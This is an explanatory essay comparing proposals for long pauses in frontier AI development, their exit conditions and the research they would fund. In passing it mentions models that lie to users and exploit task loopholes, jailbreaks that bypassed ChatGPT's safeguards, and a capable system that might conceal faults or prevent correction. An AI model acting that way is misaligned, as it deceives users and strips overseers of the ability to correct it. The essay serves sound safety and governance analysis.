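# Long AI pause proposals: how long each would last and what research it is meant to fund

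## What a long pause is and which plans propose one

A long pause is a halt or deep slowdown of frontier AI development, the building of the most capable AI systems of the day, that is meant to last years or decades. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems at the largest scale their money and chips allow. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several plans for a long pause, but no government has adopted one. Their proponents fear that someone will build a machine far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to make it safe, and they want a pause to give researchers more time. They disagree about how long it should last and what researchers should do during it.

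### Training, superintelligence and alignment

A company trains a modern AI model using an automated process that adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, until the model performs well on tasks the company has chosen. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can work it out from the weights with much confidence. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and its size is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations those chips perform.

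Regulators can set a limit on that count, called a FLOP threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either from scratch would break the rule. Such thresholds become less effective over time because better algorithms and data produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so the proposal would also restrict some research into algorithms.

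Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. AI at roughly human level on all of them would probably come first, and it worries the planners mainly because it could do AI research and so speed up the arrival of ASI.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. That case is the difficult one. Developers who find a fault in a weaker system can retrain it, but a more capable system might conceal the fault or prevent them from acting on it, and they would then be unable to correct it later.

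### The case for more calendar time

The argument for a long pause rests partly on how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that in five years AIs had gone from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They expect progress to speed up if AI systems take over AI research, and they cite independent experts whose median estimates for when that will happen range from 2028 to 2033. Substantially superhuman AI could then follow within months or a few years.

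Alignment has progressed slowly by comparison. Developers still cannot give a model a specific goal by editing its weights. Outsiders can still bypass models' restrictions with carefully worded inputs ("jailbreaks"), and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users, despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues consider these the easy problems and argue that the hard ones are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

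The argument depends mostly on that last claim. Engineers normally learn by studying failures. If the first serious failure may also be the last, the research has to be done before superintelligence arrives. Advocates of a long pause doubt that working faster will be enough, so they want to delay superintelligence. Aaron Scher, the agreement's lead author, complained in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that the strategy of racing ahead of China leaves only a couple of months for all the safety problems that might need solving. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the newest plan, told Axios for its *First look* that he wants development to stretch over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

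Jailbreaks and lying models are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but they don't show whether alignment needs five more years or fifty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their view that developers are off track. They argue instead from risk, noting that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that regulators in other fields, such as nuclear power, act against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Their evidence includes a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Such a survey gives a reason to pause but can't establish how long the pause should last.

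Some critics also dispute the claim about capability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a long survey of responses to the newest plan, gives the most prominence to the objection that superintelligence is not coming any time soon. It quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible and does not accept that superintelligence would bring near-omnipotence. Mowshowitz thinks the sceptics are wrong about the timing, but that anyone who shares their view should oppose such a plan and say so plainly. That seems right, because someone who expects no superintelligence would see only drawbacks in a pause.

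### Shorter pauses

Several better-known pauses are much shorter. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a weeks-long pause in part of its own training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an extra year or two in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

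A company can pause for a few weeks on its own authority, but a pause of years needs more than one government. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Nearly every plan for a long pause therefore centers on an international agreement.

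### The plans, 2023 to 2026

The first treaty drafts date from 2023. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, both of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote one as a template for world leaders. Its main provision is a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it, and a state could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the same cap, a multinational consortium for democratic oversight of advanced AI, and compulsory safety evaluations. A second treaty text from 2023, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, circulated as a "treaty blueprint". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends its own conditional treaty, cites both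 treaty texts.

ControlAI followed with a fuller plan for policymakers, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), on 7 October 2024. Countries would first pass measures strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining those measures. Only then would scientists work on the foundations of AI that people can control, including a science of measuring intelligence and AI that is safe by design, with limits engineers can specify and check in advance. ControlAI's later campaign for this plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, invites any citizen or organisation to lobby lawmakers, in the hope that national laws will build pressure for a treaty.

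Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, have signed a one-sentence public statement from October 2025 that makes much the same proposal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. This is an exit condition, meaning what must be true before development may resume. The statement gives no mechanism or date.

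Scher and colleagues published their agreement the next month to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. All four are on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They wrote for governments and AI governance researchers, and included a complete treaty text with commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the FLOP thresholds, track AI chips and forbid groups of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The halt would last until the world has dealt with the risks, "potentially decades". They concede that the political will does not exist and that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. The work has since appeared in conference proceedings under the same title.

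*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related document on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration.

The newest plan is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit research group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended badly. Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story. A forum post titled *ai 2040 plan a thread* lists its six authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).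 The United States and China locate nearly all AI chips, move them into data centres that both can inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at what the authors call top-expert-dominating AI, meaning systems that match or beat the best human experts while being cheaper and faster. Large numbers of those systems then work on alignment under heavy guard. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story, ten years later than the authors say it would have come without the deal.

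Accounts of how long Plan A lasts differ, and their figures may cover different parts of the plan. The scenario schedules about five years of controlled scaling and then about five more at the top-expert level, or about ten years from the start of the deal. Semafor reported a pause of "a couple of years". Alexander writes of roughly ten years at the ceiling, which cannot fit between his own dates of the mid-2030s and 2040.

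The same authors describe other courses that governments might take. Under Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time, under Plan C it uses its lead to proceed more cautiously, and Plan D is an open race. Under Plan S, the most relevant alternative here, governments halt capability growth for at least several years. In the version that appeals most to Lifland, the halt would last at least three to five years, after which capabilities would grow much more slowly than in Plan A. The team prefers Plan A, though not by a wide margin, largely because it doubts that a halt would hold. One of its members told a reader, in the comments under the AI Futures Project announcement, that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written and hopes that an attempt at it would frighten world leaders into Plan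 S.

These proposals do not predict that governments will act. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A or something like it has a 5–20% chance of happening according to its authors, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

| Plan | Author and date | What stops | Stated length | Research named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
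| Global compute cap treaty | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Development of AI above an agreed compute limit | No term in its summary; a state may leave on six months' notice | None among the main provisions |
| A Narrow Path | Miotti and colleagues for ControlAI, October 2024 | Development of superintelligence | 20 years | Science and measurement of intelligence; safe-by-design AI |
| Superintelligence statement | Public signatories, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | None |
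| International agreement | Scher and colleagues at MIRI, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that advances towards superintelligence | Until the risks are dealt with, potentially decades | Alignment, in general terms |
| Plan A | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Growth beyond a shared, rising ceiling; then all growth past top-expert level | About ten years, to 2040 | Alignment research by AI systems under guard |
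| Plan S | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | All growth in capability | At least three to five years in Lifland's preferred version | Sketched only briefly |

The plans in the table are different kinds of document. The compute cap and the MIRI agreement are written as treaty text, so a lawyer can check whom each article binds and to what. *A Narrow Path* is a policy plan that sets goals for each phase and proposes measures to reach them, and its "20 years" is a target that policymakers could write into law. Plan A is a year-by-year scenario with more than a dozen technical supplements, and its "2040" is closer to an illustration of what a decade of good decisions might achieve. Alexander says that the quick move to superintelligence after 2040 is there for narrative flow, and that if the AI systems of the day wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them until 2100. Richard Ngo, who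 criticised drafts for the team, advised it to remove the dates altogether.

Most of the plans state a purpose for the pause, but hardly any include a research budget. The treaty on the book's website comes closest. Under *Article III*, member states must pay for the new agency's regular budget on a scale derived from the United Nations', but money for research on alignment and on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) would come from voluntary contributions. Alexander puts the research effort in Plan A at tens of billions of researcher-years, which is a measure of labour rather than money, and AI systems would supply nearly all of it.

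## Setting the length: a fixed term, a condition or a schedule

Anyone drafting a long pause has to specify when it ends. They can set a number of years, set a condition that must be met first, or let capabilities rise to a chosen level and hold them there until going further looks safe. The choice matters mainly if research runs late or experts disagree about the results, because the wording then determines who may restart development and what happens if nobody can agree.

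### A number of years

Among the main plans, only ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* gives a specific number of years for its halt. It aims for measures that would hold for at least 20 years if governments carried them out correctly. The figure describes how durable the measures should be, so it doesn't oblige anyone to lift the ban after 20 years.

The 20-year term makes more sense as an allowance for everything the plan has to fit in than as an estimate of how long the science will take. Miotti and colleagues start from the point that nobody has a method for controlling something more intelligent than humans, or can tell in advance how intelligent an advanced AI will be. That is a good reason to stop, but it would support a pause of 10 or 40 years equally well. The research starts in earnest only once the international institutions are in place, and the diplomacy alone could use up much of the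 time. Scher and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START, their 1991 arms-reduction treaty, on and off for nine years. A similar delay would leave eleven years for the research.

A fixed term is easy to administer. Nobody has to certify that researchers have solved alignment, universities can open ten-year programmes, and investors know to put their money elsewhere. But the drafters still have to decide what happens when the term ends. If a 20-year ban lapses unless governments renew it, well-funded laboratories will spend year 19 getting ready, and anyone who wants to resume development only has to block the renewal. If the ban stays until governments repeal it, 20 years is a minimum and the actual length depends on a later judgement about safety. *A Narrow Path* calls for "at least" 20 years, which fits the second reading better. It therefore seems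 to need an exit condition too, but its executive summary gives only the general goal of transformative AI under human control, without specifying a test or who would judge whether it had been met.

The cost also grows with the length of the pause. starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed the plan, lists four conditions its policies must satisfy: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps every system below superhuman level at general tasks. The reviewer finds these conditions fairly costly and expects the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular. Twenty years is five American presidential terms, and each new administration could reconsider the pause.

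### A condition, and someone to judge it

The October 2025 statement calls for broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in but names no one to judge whether they have been reached, which is reasonable in a text of one sentence. Anyone who copied it into law would have to decide which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus broad, and whether public buy-in means a referendum, a series of polls or a vote in a legislature. Under the second requirement, the public could still refuse even if researchers solved alignment to every expert's satisfaction. Neither the 2023 compute cap treaty nor the MIRI agreement gives the public that power.

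*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would let an international agency decide when to lift the cap. States would begin by banning systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the agency could later lift that threshold if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Under the preamble's broader test, such systems should come only once the international community is confident that people can control them and that the necessary governance is in place.

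The draft's exit has three weaknesses. First, the agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, because the member states promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. Second, the agency would be responsible both for researching how to control powerful AI and for deciding whether that research had succeeded. Third, its power would cover only the compute threshold. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the computing power involved, and the article on the agency gives it no authority over that ban. After a favourable finding, the agency could remove the limit on computing power, but the systems would still be illegal. The states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but Miotti expects these reviews to lower them as algorithms improve.

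Scher and colleagues give more detail about the evidence they would want before a pause ends, though they offer their conditions as suggestions and leave the details open. They would want an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentrated power or geopolitical stability.

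Drafters might add conditions for ending a pause to win over more governments, but each added condition lengthens the expected pause. If there were four independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met by year 20, the chance of meeting all four by then would be one in sixteen. In practice the conditions would tend to be met or missed together, so the chance would be higher.

The track record raises a harder problem because it can only come from weaker systems. Building superintelligence would be banned during the halt, and weaker systems may never show the hard problems that Scher and colleagues fear. Researchers could therefore compile an excellent record over many years without testing the most worrying cases. The record would still be useful, since a field that kept failing on weak systems would clearly not be ready. But somebody would have to judge how far the results apply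 to superintelligence, and experts already disagree about that.

### Why decades, and how the MIRI agreement could end

Scher and colleagues put the length of the halt at "potentially decades" partly because it is unclear how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but say it might not be enough. Because experts disagree so widely, they want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if they later judged that acceptable. They add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want at least some years to deal with mass unemployment, human misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

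One supporter of Plan A has complained that the text blurs the claim that the world needs to halt for decades with the claim that it might need to. The supporter accepts only the second claim. If the halt might not need to last decades, the agreement needs a dependable way to end it early, because the case for writing in a long halt assumes that leaders can shorten it.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration and strict rules for ending it. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, governs the agreement, and every active decision it makes requires consensus. Amendments also require consensus and take effect when the council agrees on them. Other member states may recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. Every three years the council convenes a review conference for all members, which can assess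 whether the agreement is working but can't amend it. Scher and colleagues think the interval may need to be shorter because AI changes so quickly.

The technical limits are somewhat easier to change. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an expert agency called the Coalition Technical Body may update the FLOP thresholds unless a council member vetoes the change. In an emergency, the agency's director-general can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

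Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as a strength because it protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes the thresholds harder to tighten. They cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If the agreement's limits on algorithm research failed to slow that trend at all, then after five years a training run at the legal maximum could achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computing power at the start (3⁵ = 243), and a single council member could block any attempt to lower the threshold in response.

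A government that wants to resume on its own can withdraw, but it gains little by doing so. It must cite its supreme interests, as under the compute cap treaty, and give 12 months' notice, compared with six months under that treaty and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time it must place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control that the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with military strikes.

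On paper, then, a state that withdrew would still be far from starting a training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that stopping such a state is harder in practice, and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also note that "unlimited" treaties can end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited term, and the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. The treaty lasted 32 years, about as long as a halt of "decades" would need to last.

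MIRI doesn't expect governments to commit to a decades-long pause in a single step. The first goal in its *Summary* of its wider governance research is an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down unsafe AI projects. If governments then recognised a disaster as a warning, they might pause briefly and use the time to prepare a stable long-term moratorium. Anyone drafting the short pause has to decide whether it expires automatically. If it does, governments will be negotiating the moratorium against a deadline, with companies waiting to restart.

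### The charge that there is no exit

Some supporters of Plan A object that the MIRI agreement has no exit plan. The agreement's defenders reply that its governing body provides one, because it has authority over the rules and can approve development once researchers bring it credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use). They argue that a more specific plan would be false precision, and that the decision should be left to people who will know far more when they make it.

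The objectors reply that if the governing body starts approving more capable systems one at a time, the world is back in something close to Plan A, only later. They also argue that an agreement restricting AI research will prolong the halt by slowing some of the safety work that could produce those safety cases.

The agreement contains a legal way out, as its defenders say. The council can amend any article, and the appendix by Scher and colleagues sets out a staged path whose last two stages come after the halt begins. In the fifth stage, the world directs its capacity towards alignment and the social and political problems of superintelligence, and in the sixth it implements the solutions. But the appendix describes the sixth stage in one sentence, the conditions for lifting restrictions appear in the discussion rather than the articles, and two rival powers must agree to lift them. Any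 members the council admits later would also have a veto. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. They mention this while explaining how such treaties adapt by other means, but it also suggests that a halt could outlast the reasons for it.

A drafter could answer most of the objection without guessing what the science will look like. They could put the tests in an annex and require the council to vote on each one at every three-year review and publish its reasons. A reluctant government could still refuse to agree, but it would have to say which test it thought researchers had failed, and researchers would then know what to work on.

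### Levels of capability

Plan A lasts ten years, with about five years of managed growth in AI capability followed by a pause of about five years at the level of top experts. The AI Futures Project's end date of 2040 implies that the deal begins around 2030 and the pause around 2035. Governments go on to superintelligence only once they have very high confidence in alignment.

Plan A can set the pace of the climb in its first five years, because governments control it through the shared ceiling, but it can't set when alignment research will succeed. The next five years, spent at the ceiling, are how long that research happens to take in the story, so a government adopting the plan would be wrong to write 2040 into the text as a fixed end date. If confidence doesn't come, the pause continues, until 2100 if necessary in Scott Alexander's view.

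The reason to advance AI capabilities first is that more capable systems can do more of the work in whatever time the deal lasts. Eli Lifland prefers Plan A to a halt largely for this reason, since any such deal might fail early.

*A Narrow Path* and the MIRI agreement mostly need one large decision about when to resume, while Plan A needs many smaller ones. *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint AI regulatory regime as the linchpin of the plan, and that regime has to decide whether the next step is safe each time the ceiling rises. Critics who prefer a halt find this the least convincing part. They argue that nobody yet knows how to write regulations that reliably separate a good safety case from a bad one, and that a simple rule against training new systems until there is very strong consensus is much harder to get wrong. Lifland concedes part of this. He regards the simplicity of the initial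 halt as the main advantage of Plan S, and thinks Plan A is more likely to lead to catastrophe through a misjudgement that allows scaling too fast.

A stopping point defined by capability also has to be measurable. Scher and colleagues argue that the field can't reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so they would rather stop early than risk overshooting. They also favor stopping early because once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI research, inspectors have to monitor the running of models as well as the training of new ones, which is more intrusive. Under Plan A, such systems exist by design from the mid-2030s. The research those systems can do may justify a pause at that level, but each year of it needs closer supervision than a year of the MIRI halt.

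The public would also be waiting in very different circumstances. Under the MIRI agreement, people keep the AI they already have and give up improvements. In the Plan A scenario, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, and most of the economic change has already happened when the pause at the ceiling begins. That might make waiting easier, since people would have less to gain from the next step. But governments might also have to make the plan's most careful decision while still coping with the loss of nearly all paid employment.

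Its authors' preferred version of Plan S reverses the order, starting with a halt and then allowing slower scaling. The halt lasts at least three to five years to give governments time to build a system that can manage scaling at all. Lifland has also suggested an upper limit, which is rare among these plans. Even if the deal were very unlikely to fail, he thinks Plan S should aim for superintelligence eventually, probably within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would continue to threaten the world in the meantime. MIRI's researchers also write of a superintelligence that humanity will eventually develop. The two camps disagree much more about how long to wait, and at what level, than about whether to go ahead eventually.

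### Year 12, with the experts divided

Suppose a plan has been in force for 12 years, and leading alignment researchers are evenly split on whether alignment is solved.

| Plan | Position in year 12 | What would allow superintelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | Eight years short of the 20-year minimum | No test in its summary | Ban continues |
| Superintelligence statement | Prohibition in force | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Prohibition continues |
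| Compute cap treaty | At least 12 annual reviews held | Agency finds compelling evidence; separate ban on superintelligence also has to go | Agency may lift the compute cap but need not |
| MIRI agreement | Fourth three-yearly review | Consensus of the United States and China | Halt continues unless both agree |
| Plan A | About seven years at top-expert level, two years later than in the story | Very high confidence in alignment | Pause continues |
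| Plan S | Seven to nine years into slow scaling, if the halt lasted only its minimum | Safety test not worked out in detail | Slow scaling can continue, short of superintelligence |

Most of the plans would continue the pause, but some are more vulnerable than others to pressure to end it. *A Narrow Path* is the least vulnerable because it gives expert opinion no formal role before year 20, which leaves the two sides eight more years to settle the matter. The compute cap treaty is the most vulnerable. Its agency can relax the cap if it finds the evidence compelling, and after a decade of work on the problem it might well side with the optimists. Disagreement among experts would not legally require it to wait.

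The MIRI agreement has a review conference due that year, where the question could be debated officially. If Washington were persuaded and Beijing weren't, the council would fail to reach consensus and the thresholds would stay where they are. Washington could give notice that it was withdrawing, but by year 13 it would have had to give up or disable the chips it wanted to use. More plausibly, the two governments might agree on an experiment that could change the doubters' minds. According to MIRI, the technical body may authorise certain specialised training runs, including some for narrow safety purposes. But if the doubters were right, an experiment large enough to settle the question might itself be dangerous.

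The council might also restart AI development for a reason unrelated to alignment. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the evidence of a covert project were strong enough, a government could vote to resume even if it agreed with the pessimists about alignment.

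Under Plan A, it is unclear who the experts would be. By year 12, AI systems would have been doing nearly all the alignment research for years. If their opinions counted, a developer could change the balance of opinion by running more copies of one model, and the opinions would come from the kind of system whose trustworthiness was in doubt. If only humans counted, they would be voting on work that few of them had done or could fully check. A treaty that relies on expert agreement should define whose agreement counts, preferably before anyone knows what the experts think.

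The reason for the split matters more than its size. Another year of work may persuade the pessimists if their objection is that one method has failed a particular test. But if they think that no result from a weaker system can show what a stronger one will do, ten more years of similar results will not change their minds, and a pause that can end only when there is consensus will continue.

The judges would need to estimate three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if they go ahead now, *q* the chance if they go ahead next year instead, and *h* the chance that the year of waiting brings its own catastrophe, for example through a war or a covert project. Waiting one year gives a total risk of *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*, so it is the better choice if this is below *p*. Suppose we crudely treat the divided experts as even odds, so that *p* is 50%, and *h* is 2%. If a year of research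 would lower the risk to 45%, waiting gives about 46%, and they should wait. If it would lower the risk only to 49%, waiting gives about 50%, which is no improvement. These figures are invented, and a proper comparison would look more than one year ahead, but the example shows that a 50% risk is not a sufficient reason to wait unless the judges also have grounds for thinking that the research is still making progress.

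## Research programme one: a science of intelligence and AI that is safe by design

Whether a longer pause lowers the risk depends on what researchers do during it. In the last phase of *A Narrow Path*, scientists would learn to measure intelligence, and engineers would then build AI to a specification, as they build bridges and reactors. A science of intelligence would let developers predict a system's capabilities before training it, and safe-by-design engineering would let them show in advance what it will not do. With both, they could build transformative AI, which would automate much of the economy and speed up science but remain a tool under human control.

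Andrea Miotti described what this research would produce in the Future of Life Institute's October 2024 podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He expects a controlled system to look much like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, perhaps extended to most of chemistry and biology. Such a system would not act against people on its own, but he concedes that it could still help someone develop a new pathogen. Even if the research succeeded completely, it would therefore remove only the danger of losing control of AI, and governments would still have to prevent misuse.

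### A yardstick for intelligence

Miotti compares AI today to physics before anyone could measure temperature. People can tell that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but they have no unit for the difference. Developers do have scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that relate performance to computing power and data. These predict that ten times the computing power will produce a better model, but according to Miotti, they don't predict when a model will start to persuade people or write code at a given human level. If a theory could predict this, regulators could work out where AI becomes able to overpower humanity, set the legal limit well below that point, and allow everything under the limit.

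He would start by testing AI systems on real work. Researchers would give them the same tasks as remote employees and record where they fail and how much of the job they can do, such as 80% or 90% of a salesperson's work. Comparing two models' exam scores reveals much less about how either compares with a person.

The interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that engineering usually comes before theory. People built steam engines, for example, then saw them fail and improved them. Miotti replied that there might be no second attempt after a failed superintelligence. He also said that the designers of the first atomic bomb used theory to estimate, before testing it, whether a test would ignite the atmosphere. He added, though, that some later explosions were far larger than their makers expected. Theory evidently reduces surprises but doesn't eliminate them, so a safety margin for AI would also have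 to allow for errors in the theory.

Researchers have already begun this work. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 rubrics to describe the demands a task makes and the abilities a model has. Comparing the two predicts whether the model will succeed, even on tasks it has never encountered, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* adds that the scales' dimensions come from research on the abilities of humans, animals and AI systems, so the scales don't depend on which models are tested.

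That is fairly close to the yardstick Miotti wants. The method can predict how a finished model will do on a new task, but only after researchers have used the model's test results to draw up its profile. A regulator deciding whether to permit a training run has a harder problem, because it needs to know what a model will be able to do before the model exists.

The scales also lack a natural unit. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* starts from an existing index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and adds groups of people as test-takers. Models have now passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though according to the post this may reflect breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. Results exist for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the calculation needs extra assumptions, such as a fixed ranking of the human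 groups. Another post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the original index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This matters for Miotti's safety margin because an engineer can limit a bridge to half its breaking load, but nobody knows what half the intelligence of a superintelligence would mean.

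The order of the phases makes the problem worse. *A Narrow Path* requires governments to keep AI below superhuman level from the start, but the science needed to identify that level comes in the last phase. Until then, governments would have to judge capability largely by computing power. Miotti considers this the best proxy available but an unreliable one, partly because a model can become more capable without more training by computing for longer before it answers. Anyone adopting the plan should probably move measurement to the first phase.

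### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

For safe-by-design engineering, Miotti points to work by David "davidad" Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the main paper on the subject with 15 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone can't establish that an AI system is safe, since testers may miss a serious fault. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. The paper says AI should follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

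Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proposed action or program against both and produces either a proof that it is safe or an upper limit on the probability that it is not. The AI making the proposal can remain a black box, because the verifier checks its output.

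Suppose an AI schedules the pump for a town's water tank, which overflows at 10 metres. In the world model, the pump raises the level by 0.9 to 1.1 metres an hour, and the townspeople lower it by 0 to 0.6 metres an hour. The specification is that the level must never exceed 10 metres. The tank stands at 8 metres, and the AI proposes to pump for two hours. The verifier calculates the worst case, 8 + 2 × 1.1 = 10.2 metres, and rejects the plan. The AI then proposes to pump for an hour and a half. The worst case is now 9.65 metres, so the verifier approves the new plan.

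The model only needed a range wide enough to include whatever people might do, so nobody had to predict when they would take showers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way in general, with the verifier checking a plan against every behaviour in the range. But if engineers make the range wide enough to be certain of covering everything, few useful plans may pass.

Now suppose the tank's hatch is broken and a storm adds half a metre of water an hour. The approved plan could take the level to 10.4 metres and flood the street. The proof is correct, but the world model doesn't include rain. The engineers can add it, but they can't be sure they have thought of everything else.

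The specification has gaps too. A plan that never ran the pump would satisfy it, even though the town would run out of water in just over 13 hours at the highest rate of use. The engineers could add a minimum level, but a plan that left stale water in the tank for days would still satisfy the specification. Such gaps become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, and a specification good enough for a simple pump controller could be far too loose for a superintelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks safety can stop doing so once a strong optimiser pursues it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

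Monitoring can catch some of these errors. If a sensor showed the water rising faster than 1.1 metres an hour, the operators would know the model was wrong, and a backup controller could stop the pump. Verifying shorter plans also helps. If the model has at most probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan the verifier has proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. For a 99% guarantee over the same 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps.

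### What engineers have proved, and at what cost

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, is well established for small, critical pieces of software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers estimate that proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. Miotti also mentions software for military helicopters and nuclear facilities.

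Even these proofs depend on a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. An AI system usually also has to operate in a much less predictable environment. *Research Priorities* explains that programmers verify ordinary software against a fixed and known model of a computer, whereas a robot's designers know its surroundings only partly.

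AI could greatly reduce the labour of writing proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop in which one model translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and a second tries to prove them. The successes then become training data for both. A checker with a few hundred lines of human-written code can confirm each proof, so nobody has to trust or even understand the AI that wrote it. In 2024 they thought a complete system might be possible "in the coming years", and AI systems have become much better at mathematics since.

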